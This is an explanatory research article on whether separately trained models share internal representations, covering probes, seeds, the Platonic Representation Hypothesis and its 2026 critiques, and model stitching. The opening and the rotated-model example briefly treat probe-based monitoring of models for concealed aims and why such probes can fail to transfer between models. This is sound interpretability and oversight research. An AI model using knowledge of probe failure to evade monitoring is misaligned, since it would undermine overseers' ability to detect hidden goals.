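# Which kinds of knowledge are shared across independently trained AI models, and which are specific to one

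## What would it mean for two separately trained models to know the same thing?

Companies and research groups train AI models separately, usually on their own selections of text, yet the models often answer questions alike. Researchers compare them to find out how similar they are internally: whether they organise what they have learned in the same way, reach their answers by the same steps, and keep the relevant parts in the same place. This matters partly because one way to watch a model for dangerous knowledge or concealed aims is to read its internal states, and a tool built for one model works on another only if the two share the features it relies on.

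### Background

A neural network is a chain of simple numerical operations, grouped into layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the pattern of activations that stands for an input or a concept is a representation. In a layer with 1,000 units, or neurons, each input corresponds to a point in 1,000-dimensional space, and much of the research comparing models is about the geometry of those points. A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

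A training run is one complete training of a model. It starts with random weights, which an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts step by step until the model predicts a large body of text (the corpus) well. The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, typically the starting weights and the order of the data. The same code and corpus with two different seeds give two different models. A training run produces a base model, which developers then fine-tune by training it further, for a shorter time, on selected examples such as helpful conversations. One base model can have many fine-tuned versions.

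A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a cutoff. Researchers add a steering vector to the activations while the model runs to push its behaviour in some direction, such as towards refusing requests. AUROC is a score for detectors such as probes. It equals the chance that the detector rates a randomly picked positive case above a randomly picked negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

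### Four senses of "the same"

Two models can match in their outputs, in how they organize concepts, in the procedure they use to reach an answer, or in where in the model that procedure runs. A match in one of these respects does not guarantee a match in the next.

Networks can produce the same outputs while arranging information differently inside, and this is clearest in small networks that mathematicians can analyse completely. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with two layers and no nonlinear steps. Such a network turns an input x into a hidden representation W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, changes the hidden representation but not the output. This leaves so much freedom that, for a task linking items to their places in a hierarchy, the researchers could choose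 weights that arranged the hidden points in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly.

They also found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights removed this freedom and forced the network into an arrangement that reflects the task. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs did not. If large models turn out to arrange concepts alike, the reason may be some such extra pressure in training, beyond solving the same problem. The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, though simulations with nonlinear networks agreed.

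A related theorem applies to language models. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) analyses a class of models, including GPT-style language models, in which the probability of a next token y after a text x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Here f(x) is the model's final representation of the text and g(y) is a vector for the token. Suppose two such models, with final representations f(x) and f′(x) of the same size, give exactly the same probabilities for every text. Each ratio of two token probabilities gives a linear equation for f(x), and with enough different tokens these equations determine f(x). It follows that f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A, so the two final representations are the same up to a linear map.

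Matching outputs guarantee linearly related representations only if the match is exact. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' output probabilities can be as close as one likes under the standard measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, while no linear map connects their final representations. Their construction shuffles the token vectors of one model and makes all of them very long. Both models then put nearly all their probability on the same top answer. They differ in the tiny probabilities of the other answers, which barely affect the divergence. The researchers saw a similar effect in image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) later examined which measure of closeness in outputs would be strict enough to guarantee similar representations.

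Similar representations do not guarantee similar outputs either, according to Braun and colleagues, because the same hidden layer can feed different output weights. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similar representations do guarantee similar function, but the disagreement is mostly about definitions. That paper is about what information a representation preserves, and two representations that preserve the whole input also preserve the answer to any question about it. Each network's output layer may or may not use that information.

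Two models can also arrange what they represent in the same way but use different procedures to compute it. For example, two networks that add single digits might both place the sums in order along a line in their last layer. One network might store all hundred answers in a table, while the other counts up from the first digit. Comparing their last layers would show no difference. To tell the networks apart, a researcher has to trace the circuit, the set of components that together carry out the task.

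Two models can also run the same procedure in different places. If the neurons within a layer are reordered and their connections are reordered to match, the network computes exactly what it did before. Separately trained models show something similar. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads, the components of a language model that draw information from other positions in the text. He searched for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their position varied much more. In the smallest models, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend,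 not what they contribute to predictions, so his evidence for a shared procedure is partial.

Trott lists several ways in which two circuits can correspond. He counts matching function as the minimum, and says circuits can also match in position, timing during training, relations to other components, and geometry in the space of weights or activations.

### A rotated model

A two-dimensional example shows why these distinctions matter to anyone building a monitor. Model A represents "true" as the point (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1). Model B represents the same pair rotated clockwise by 90 degrees, so "true" is (0, −1) and "false" is (1, 0). The two points have the same arrangement in both models, each at distance 1 from the origin, at a right angle to each other and √2 apart.

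A probe with weights (1, 0) and a cutoff of 0.5 works perfectly on model A, where it scores "true" as 1 and "false" as 0. On model B the scores are reversed, so the probe labels both points wrongly and its AUROC falls from 1 to 0. (If the rotation had been anticlockwise, the scores would be 0 and −1, and the probe would label both points "false" but still rank them correctly.) Steering fails too. The vector from "false" to "true" is (1, −1) in model A and (−1, −1) in model B. These are at right angles, so adding A's vector to B's activations moves them no nearer to "true".

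Once we know the rotation, we can easily adapt the probe to model B by changing its weights to (0, −1). Finding the rotation normally requires running the same inputs through both models and fitting a map between the two sets of activations. Model stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another, depends on this kind of map.

Researchers must choose how much two arrangements can differ and still count as the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, describes options ranging from reordering neurons, through rotations and reflections, to any invertible linear map. Rotations preserve all distances and angles, but invertible linear maps generally don't. Allowing any invertible linear map can also be too permissive, because almost any two representations count as equivalent if a layer has more neurons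 than the test has inputs. Widely used scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignore rotation, so they would rate models A and B as identical. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on one model will work on the other.

### Degrees of independence

If two models agree, how surprising that is depends on how separate they were to begin with.

| Pair of models | What they have in common | What differs |
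|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes of one base model | All of the base model's training | The shorter training afterwards |
| Same starting weights, different data order | Starting weights, corpus, design of the network | The order of the text |
| Different seeds | Corpus, design of the network | Starting weights and usually data order |
| Different corpora | Often the design and the developer | Starting weights and text |
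| Different developers | Much public text, sometimes each other's outputs | Most other choices |

Models usually count as independently trained if they fall in the row for different seeds or any later row. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even when both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

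Models fine-tuned from the same base model remain closely related even after much more training. Zhu and colleagues could still trace Llemma, a mathematics model, to Meta's Llama 2 after a further 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of what Llama 2 had received. The shared origin also affects behaviour. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the pretraining seed accounted for about 90% of the variation in how fine-tuned models generalised.

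Sharing starting weights does much less to keep two models similar than sharing a base model does. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a small image network, altered one slightly and trained both on identical data in identical order. Near the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions. They tested this by moving in a straight line from one set of final weights to the other, and the error rose in between, even after they reordered the neurons to match. The same change had far less effect once 0.5% of training had passed, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. With some language models, however, longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable.

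The effects of starting weights and data order may not separate cleanly. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* pairs the starting weights of each of ten seeds with the data orders of the other nine, which gives ninety new runs. Reusing only the weights or only the data order of a seed that had done well gave no advantage (correlations of −0.12 and 0.02). Performance depended on the combination, although some of this could be noise because each combination was run only once. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that neither factor changed accuracy on familiar kinds of input but both altered behaviour on unfamiliar ones by similar amounts, so two seeds can perform alike on an ordinary test and still differ on other inputs.

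The training recipe also matters. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall size of the starting weights in small image networks. Under plain gradient descent with a low learning rate, test accuracy differed by up to 26.5 percentage points depending on that size, even though every network had fitted its training data. Under Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, the gap was 4.3 points, and a well-tuned standard recipe removed it. These results are about the scale of the starting weights, not the random draw, so they don't show that different seeds produce similar networks.

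Models from different developers are not always independently trained. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B. One of their tests checks whether matching neurons are in the same positions in both models. The order of neurons is arbitrary, so independently trained models have no reason to share it, and a match means that one model very probably descends from the other or both from a common ancestor. Tests of this family identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 design. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests for a developer who suspects that another model derives from its own. These tests use a record of the order in which the developer's model was trained on its data.

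Even models with no common ancestor share sources, because developers draw on overlapping parts of the public web and some train on text generated by other companies' models. Such models can still be independent as Zhu and colleagues define it. So if two models give the same wrong date for a minor battle, they may have learned it from the same web page, or one may have learned it from the other. Outsiders can seldom check, because developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data secret. Agreement between different companies' models is therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency in learning than one would expect from the number of companies.

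### PolyPythias

Comparisons between seeds avoid some of this uncertainty, because the researcher knows exactly what the models share. The main open resource is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extends the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). All 50 training runs used the same 300-billion-token collection of mostly English text, and the seed determined both the starting weights and how documents were shuffled and packed together. The release includes 154 snapshots of each run, so researchers can also see when a trait appears. The models are very small by current standards, and they share a corpus, a design and a developer.

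At a given size, nearly all seeds reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and improved at similar points in training. But agreement on individual questions was only moderate, so models with similar scores often differed in which questions they got right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 early on, probably because all the models were still giving the same poor default answers, then settled at about 0.5. Model size may affect how much models agree. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the output probabilities of larger models became more similar again late in training, while those of the smallest never did.

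Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven properties of language, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. The probes' success followed much the same course in every seed. This is evidence that all the models contained the same information, but because each model had its own probes, it doesn't show whether one model's probe would have worked on another.

In two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, training error spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly. Statistics of their weights had diverged from those of the other runs long before accuracy fell, but a reliable forecast of final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A study that includes one of these runs can mistake a training failure for ordinary variation between seeds. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) includes seed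 3 and identifies it as anomalous.

At 160 million parameters, the suite also includes extra runs that are supposed to vary only the starting weights or only the data order. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the "weight-seed" runs have the same starting weights and data order as the original model. They still ended about as far from it as the runs with a different data order did, much as one would expect from the butterfly effect. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* used these variants to suggest that data order matters somewhat more than starting weights, but its comparison may not have varied the starting weights at all.

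## Do models arrange concepts in the same way?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT (2024) proposed that AI models arrange concepts more similarly as they improve. They wrote that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should end up with much the same picture of it.

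As in the rotated-model example above, the hypothesis is about which inputs a model places close together and which far apart, regardless of the axes it uses. Several groups tested it again in 2026, and their conclusions seem to contradict one another. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured similarity.

### Two measures of similarity

Suppose a researcher runs the same n inputs through models A and B. Let X be a table with one row of A's activations for each input, and Y the same for B, with the average of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

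CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score is near 1 when the pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other, and by corresponding amounts. CKA ignores rotations and any uniform change of scale. It does not ignore a change that stretches some directions more than others, and the directions in which activations vary most dominate the score.

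The other measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, uses only the k inputs that lie closest to each input:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in model A, and the vertical bars denote the number of neighbours the two sets share. Overlap does not reflect the distances to these neighbours, their order, or anything beyond the k-th neighbour.

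A small example shows how the two differ. Suppose each model places five concepts along a line, at these positions:

| | cat | dog | horse | car | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

Model A separates animals from vehicles, while model B puts the horse next to the car, perhaps because people ride in or on both. With k = 1, three concepts have the same nearest neighbour in both models: "cat" has "dog", "dog" has "cat", and "lorry" has "car". The other two differ, since the nearest neighbour of "horse" is "dog" in A and "car" in B, and the nearest neighbour of "car" is "lorry" in A and "horse" in B. Three of the five match, so the overlap is 0.6. Two unrelated models would average k/(n − 1), or 0.25.

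The overlap depends heavily on k. It rises to 0.8 with k = 2, and with k = 4 it is 1 for any two models, because every item's four neighbours are all the other items.

CKA for the same positions is 0.83, which in one dimension equals the squared correlation. If "lorry" in model B moves from 11 to 100, no nearest neighbours change, so the overlap at k = 1 stays at 0.6, but CKA falls to 0.55.

### The image and text experiment

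Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 images from Wikipedia through vision models and the images' captions through language models. They then tested whether images that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The language models came from three open families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models included DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, and CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions. For each pair of models, the researchers measured the overlap between the 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10) for every combination of layers and kept the highest score, since similarity varies with depth.

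Language models that were better at predicting web text overlapped more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger vision models also overlapped more with the language models. CLIP overlapped the most, as expected, because it was trained on images paired with text. Language models that overlapped more with the vision model DINOv2 also tended to score higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

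A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text are unusually independent. They share no starting weights or training examples, so copying is unlikely to explain what they have in common. Models within one family are less independent, since a developer usually trains every size on much the same corpus, and the rising line is based partly on comparisons within families.

The highest score without any caption training was about 0.16, meaning that two models shared an average of about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues did not settle whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the structure still different. They first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbour overlap because, they argued, exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange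 and Bill Gates, may not matter.

A second comparison covered 78 vision models. Those that did well on more of 19 visual tasks resembled one another closely, while the weaker ones varied. This fits the idea that good models are all alike, but 49 of the 78 had the same small design and training method and differed only in their training images, some of which were synthetic. The weak models may therefore have varied because they were trained on different images.

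### Why would models converge?

Huh and colleagues gave three explanations. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each new task or batch of data rules some out. The second is that a larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists, whereas two small models may learn different approximations of it. The third is that training favours simple solutions. A very large model could fit its data in many complicated ways, but penalties on large weights, and tendencies of deep networks that researchers only partly understand, push it towards simpler ones. Huh and colleagues supported these explanations with earlier work and did not test them separately.

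Braun and colleagues' work on linear networks suggests that the last explanation must account for much of the similarity. More tasks narrow down what a network computes, but they showed that networks can perform the same computation with many different hidden arrangements. Something in training must therefore make some arrangements more likely than others that work equally well.

Huh and colleagues also worked out what models might converge to, in an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and each kind of data records every event in its own way, with exactly one image and one sentence per event. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Its best strategy is to make the inner product of two representations equal, up to a constant, to the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

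PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

The PMI of a and b is positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance. If two events each occur in 10% of time windows and occur together in 4%, their PMI is log(0.04/0.01), or about 1.4. Images and sentences each correspond one to one with events, so they occur together with the same probabilities as the events do. An image model and a text model therefore learn the same table of similarities.

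"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses colour to illustrate how images and text can lead to similar arrangements of concepts. It counts which colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and separately uses language models to measure the similarities between 20 colour words. After rotation and rescaling, both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of human colour perception.

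Real images and sentences do not correspond one to one, since a photograph can have many captions and a caption like "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this and gave "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of an idea that is easy to write but hard to show in a picture. They expected such differences to limit how similar models can become, but did not know whether the limit would matter in practice.

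### Calibrating against chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

The first reason is that wider models get higher CKA scores by chance. CKA's numerator adds up the squared match between every dimension of one model and every dimension of the other. Squares are never negative, so chance matches add up instead of cancelling. For two unrelated sets of standardised random numbers with d₁ and d₂ dimensions and n inputs, the expected total is d₁d₂/(n − 1). After normalisation, the chance level of CKA grows roughly as the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. The widest language model had eight times as many dimensions as the test had captions. In simulations with pure noise, CKA came close to 0.8 when the ratio of dimensions to inputs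 was high. Width hardly affects neighbour overlap, whose chance level is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours counted for each input.

Model depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. The best of 1,000 chance scores is higher on average than the best of 100.

Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, repeat the whole analysis including the search for the best layers, and do this a few hundred times. The 95th percentile of the shuffled results becomes a threshold τ, and the calibrated score is

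(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the original test, with 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between close items showed no alignment after calibration, so the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how near they were. The researchers found the same contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap with video models.

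They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This is weaker than the original claim but compatible with it, since models that agreed on global geometry would also agree on neighbours. The trend they removed was in CKA, which Huh and colleagues had already found unconvincing. The main evidence for the original claim was neighbour overlap, which remained.

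### Neighbours, trees and distances

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of items, while overlap covers only close ones. CKA also depends on how similar the items are, while overlap depends only on which items are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two differences.

They used the minimum spanning tree because they needed a measure that covers all the items but ignores the exact distances. Building the tree starts with every item separate and goes through the possible links from shortest to longest, keeping a link only if it joins two groups that are not yet connected. With n items, this leaves n − 1 links that connect everything. The score is the share of these links that two models have in common. In the five-item example, both models produce the links cat–dog, dog–horse,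 horse–car and car–lorry, so the score is 1, even though the distance from horse to car is 7 in one model and 1 in the other.

Shared tree links increased with model size, much as shared neighbours did, and the trend remained after calibration. This test used the same 1,024 images and captions and again compared 204 model pairs. Ranking the pairs by shared tree links or by shared neighbours gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.968).

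You et al. then made both measures sensitive to distance. They rescaled each model's distances and weighted each shared neighbour or link by the ratio of the shorter distance to the longer, raised to the power 1/τ. Here τ controls strictness and is unrelated to the calibration threshold. With τ = 1, a 10% mismatch reduces the weight to 0.9. With τ = 0.01, even a 1% mismatch reduces it to about 0.37.

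| Strictness setting τ | Share of neighbour score remaining | Share of tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 6% |

Scores were bound to fall as the rule became stricter, so the table mainly shows that the scores for neighbours and tree links fell at the same rate. The trend with model size also flattened in both cases, which is more informative. Agreement between models on which items belong together increased with size, but the increase was much less clear for how far apart the items are. The researchers got the same result with another definition of distance and with video models, and concluded that the pattern of relations converges at both local and global scales, while distances converge much less at either scale.

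It seems unclear how much global structure the tree captures. If no two distances are equal, the tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest link from the item to any other. Each such link can join at most two items to their nearest neighbours, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links in a tree of 1,024 items are nearest-neighbour links. Two models could therefore share many links while disagreeing about how the large groups connect. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links need not be long and that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

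### More samples and newer models

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the set, which may not be very local. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a red sports car might be a photograph of a bus, and two models can agree on that match simply because the collection has nothing closer.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million captioned images, mainly using DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. They searched for neighbours of the original 1,024 items in increasingly large collections. With k = 10, overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and with k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but the two models almost never had the same nearest neighbour. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the filtering had missed. When they instead set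 k to 1% of the collection, overlap stayed the same as the collection grew.

Collection size alone does not explain the fall. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA kept an overlap of about 0.6 at k = 1 when the collection grew to a million, and the overlap between vision models also fell far less than in the mixed pairs. Images and text seem to lead models to arrange items differently at a fine scale. For example, a vision model might group cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model groups captions that name the same make.

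Poor captions explain only part of this. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased the overlap, and Koepke and colleagues confirmed it with machine-written descriptions. But the overlap levelled off once the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, and it remained well below the overlap between two vision models.

They also measured agreement with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, vision models agreed with language models 83–92% as much as they agreed with each other when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as much by RSA. Three main directions of variation accounted for 80% of the CKA score. RSA agreement was highest, at 0.75, when the researchers kept only those three directions, and fell to 0.55 when they added the rest. So the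 models shared a broad layout but differed in the detail, and CKA mostly reflected the broad layout.

Distances among descriptions of the same type of object had almost the same ranking in six language models from several families, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Some of this agreement may come from words the descriptions share, because the researchers averaged each model's activations over all the tokens of a text. The families were also trained on overlapping parts of the web. Still, the study gives no evidence that separately trained language models differ in fine arrangement in the way that a vision model and a language model do.

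Koepke and colleagues also checked whether better language models still resemble vision models more. They fitted a line to the 19 models from the original study and tested it on 36 newer ones. On HellaSwag and a measure of text prediction, the line kept some predictive value. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, it did worse than guessing the newer models' average, and their similarity to DINOv2 levelled off. The only vision models used were four sizes of DINOv2, so DINOv2 may have set the limit. The language models were all open-weight, with at most about 70 billion parameters, which leaves out the strongest systems of 2026.

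### Where the 2026 papers conflict

| Study | Items | Local measure | Global measure | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues | 1,024 | 10 nearest neighbours | Similarities across the whole set (CKA and others) | Only the local trend clearly survives calibration |
| You and colleagues | The same 1,024 | 10 nearest neighbours | Links in a spanning tree | Both trends survive, but weaken when distances must match |
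| Koepke and colleagues | Up to 15 million | 1 or 10 nearest neighbours | Ranking of all distances (RSA), CKA | Vision and language models share coarse structure but little fine structure |

Gröger and colleagues disagree with You and colleagues about what makes a measure "global". They used the same items, and their results for neighbour overlap agree. One group calls a measure global if it depends on the sizes of similarities across the whole set, and the other if its links connect the whole set, whatever their lengths. Both results can be true, and both groups found that distances match poorly even between neighbours.

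A second apparent conflict comes from confusing how similar models are with whether they grow more similar as they improve. Gröger and colleagues found that most of the rise in global similarity as language models improve was an artefact, but this does not mean the similarity itself is one. Koepke and colleagues applied the same kind of calibration to the 1,024 Wikipedia images and still found CKA scores between vision and language models of 0.66 with short machine-written captions and 0.82 with long ones.

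Their figures also give some support to You and colleagues. Among the 19 older language models, calibrated RSA still followed language ability fairly well, with ability accounting for 60% of its variation on HellaSwag and 69% on text prediction, compared with 21% and 32% for calibrated CKA. Both measures cover all pairs of items, but RSA uses only the order of the distances, while CKA depends on their sizes. The RSA result also counts against *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which says that performance and similarity are linked only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

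The findings on fine neighbourhoods conflict, however "global" is defined. Vision and language models mostly disagree about close neighbours in a large collection, though they should agree if models in general were converging on shared local neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement in the smaller test was coarse all along, because each neighbourhood covered 1% of the items. Their evidence is strong for images and text, since pairs of models of the same kind passed the large test. The tree from You and colleagues has not been tested at that size, but its score would probably fall too, because so many of its links join nearest neighbours.

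The papers also differ on whether similarity keeps rising as models become more capable. Both Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues found that it does for neighbour overlap, but they compared images only with the older BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Koepke and colleagues tested newer models and found that the rise mostly stops. The choice of models explains this difference better than the choice of measure, because calibrated CKA and RSA levelled off too.

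### When models agree because they know little

Work on scientific models shows that agreement between models is not always a sign that they have learned something about the world, although all these studies treat it as one. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read chemical formulas written as text, some the positions of atoms in space, and some protein sequences. The 59 include a random baseline and three general language models, each counted three times with different input formats.

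On small molecules, models that read text and models that read atomic positions were more alike than the best pairs of vision and language models in the original study, by a measure that combines CKA with neighbour overlap. On crystals and other materials, models that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the best model. A model called MACE-OFF was an exception. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was unlike those of the other strong models, and it did much worse than the best of them on a broader chemical test.

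Edamadaka and colleagues then compared the models on two kinds of input. On the first, materials like those most of the models had trained on, the strong models were similar and the weak ones each differed in their own way. Training data mattered more than design. One eSEN model resembled a model of another design trained on the same data more than it resembled another eSEN trained on different data. Much of the agreement between strong models may therefore come from shared data.

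The second kind of input was larger, more varied molecules, very different from those most of the models were trained on. Nearly all the models performed poorly on them. By global measures their representations were more alike than before, but their local neighbourhoods matched less well. The representations were similar because they were crude and left out important chemical detail. The models now grouped by design and no longer by training data. A high global similarity score can therefore mean that two models have learned the same things, or that neither has learned much about the inputs.

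Philosophers raise a related objection to the word "Platonic". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot settle what a representation is about, a difficulty philosophers of mind call the disjunction problem. If something in a mind responds to horses and also to cows seen at dusk, the correlation alone does not show whether it stands for "horse" or for "horse or cow at dusk". Likewise, two models may match because both track the world, or because both track a habit of caption writers. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models are aligned but rejects the Platonic explanation. It points out that the probability distribution over events at the centre of Huh and colleagues' theory is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

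## Can one model use another model's internal states?

Similarity scores measure how closely two models' activations match, but not whether the remaining differences matter. A small difference may ruin a model's output, while a large one may have no effect. Researchers can test whether the differences matter by feeding one model's activations into another and checking whether the second model still works.

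### How stitching works

Suppose a researcher has two trained models, A and B. She freezes both, so that their weights no longer change, and cuts each one after some layer. She then trains a small map T that turns A's activations at its cut into activations of the kind B has at its own. The stitched model runs the early layers of A, then the map, then the late layers of B:

S(x) = B_late( T( A_early(x) ) )

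The map is usually affine, T(h) = Mh + b, where M is a matrix and b a vector. The last step is to compare the stitched model with B alone on new data. If B classifies 90% of images correctly and the stitched model 81%, the relative accuracy is 0.9.

The map T has to be simple, because a powerful map could learn the task by itself, and the stitched model would then do well whatever A computed. One control is to replace A with an untrained network. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes this control to measure how much unwanted learning the map does.

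Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. Their hybrid image networks were often nearly as accurate as the originals, and they could sometimes exchange early layers even between networks trained for different tasks. In 2021, Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak stitched together networks of very different designs, such as a transformer and a convolutional network.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched together image networks with the same design but different starting weights. For ResNet-20, a common design, the stitched networks nearly matched B at most layers. Cutting after the first layer gave the worst results, but relative accuracy was still 80%. Wider networks matched even better.

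CKA poorly predicted which stitches would work, and some stitches that performed equally well had different CKA scores. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* uses kernel alignment, a family of measures that includes CKA, to derive an upper bound on the error after stitching. The two results are compatible because the error can be far below the upper bound, so a stitch can work well even when alignment is low.

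### Two ways to fit the map

Researchers fit T in one of two ways. In task-loss matching, they adjust T until the stitched model gives the right answers, or the answers B would give. In direct matching, they ignore the answers and make T's output as close as possible to the activations B would have had:

minimise the average of ‖ T(A_early(x)) − B_early(x) ‖²

Direct matching is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it did much worse than task-loss matching, with accuracy collapsing at several layers but staying fairly good at others.

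The higher accuracy of task-loss matching can be misleading. Suppose B sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and represents each picture at the cut by two numbers. The first is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the second is 1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. B's late layers answer "cat" whenever the first number is positive. Model A keeps only one number, h, which is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The map T(h) = (100h, 0) gives perfect accuracy, although B never produces a point like (100, 0) and A has lost all information about whether the picture is indoors or outdoors.

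If cats and dogs are indoors equally often, direct matching gives T(h) = (h, 0). Accuracy is perfect again, but every mapped point is at distance 1 from the point B would have produced, which shows that something is missing.

### Stitches that work too well

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found signs of this problem in real networks. They trained 16 small image networks of related designs and stitched every layer of each to every layer of the others. Late layers of one network worked well with much earlier layers of another, although the researchers had expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. Stitches involving untrained networks mostly failed, so the maps were not simply solving the task themselves. The researchers suspected that the maps were producing unnatural activations that happened to trigger the right answers,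 but their test was inconclusive.

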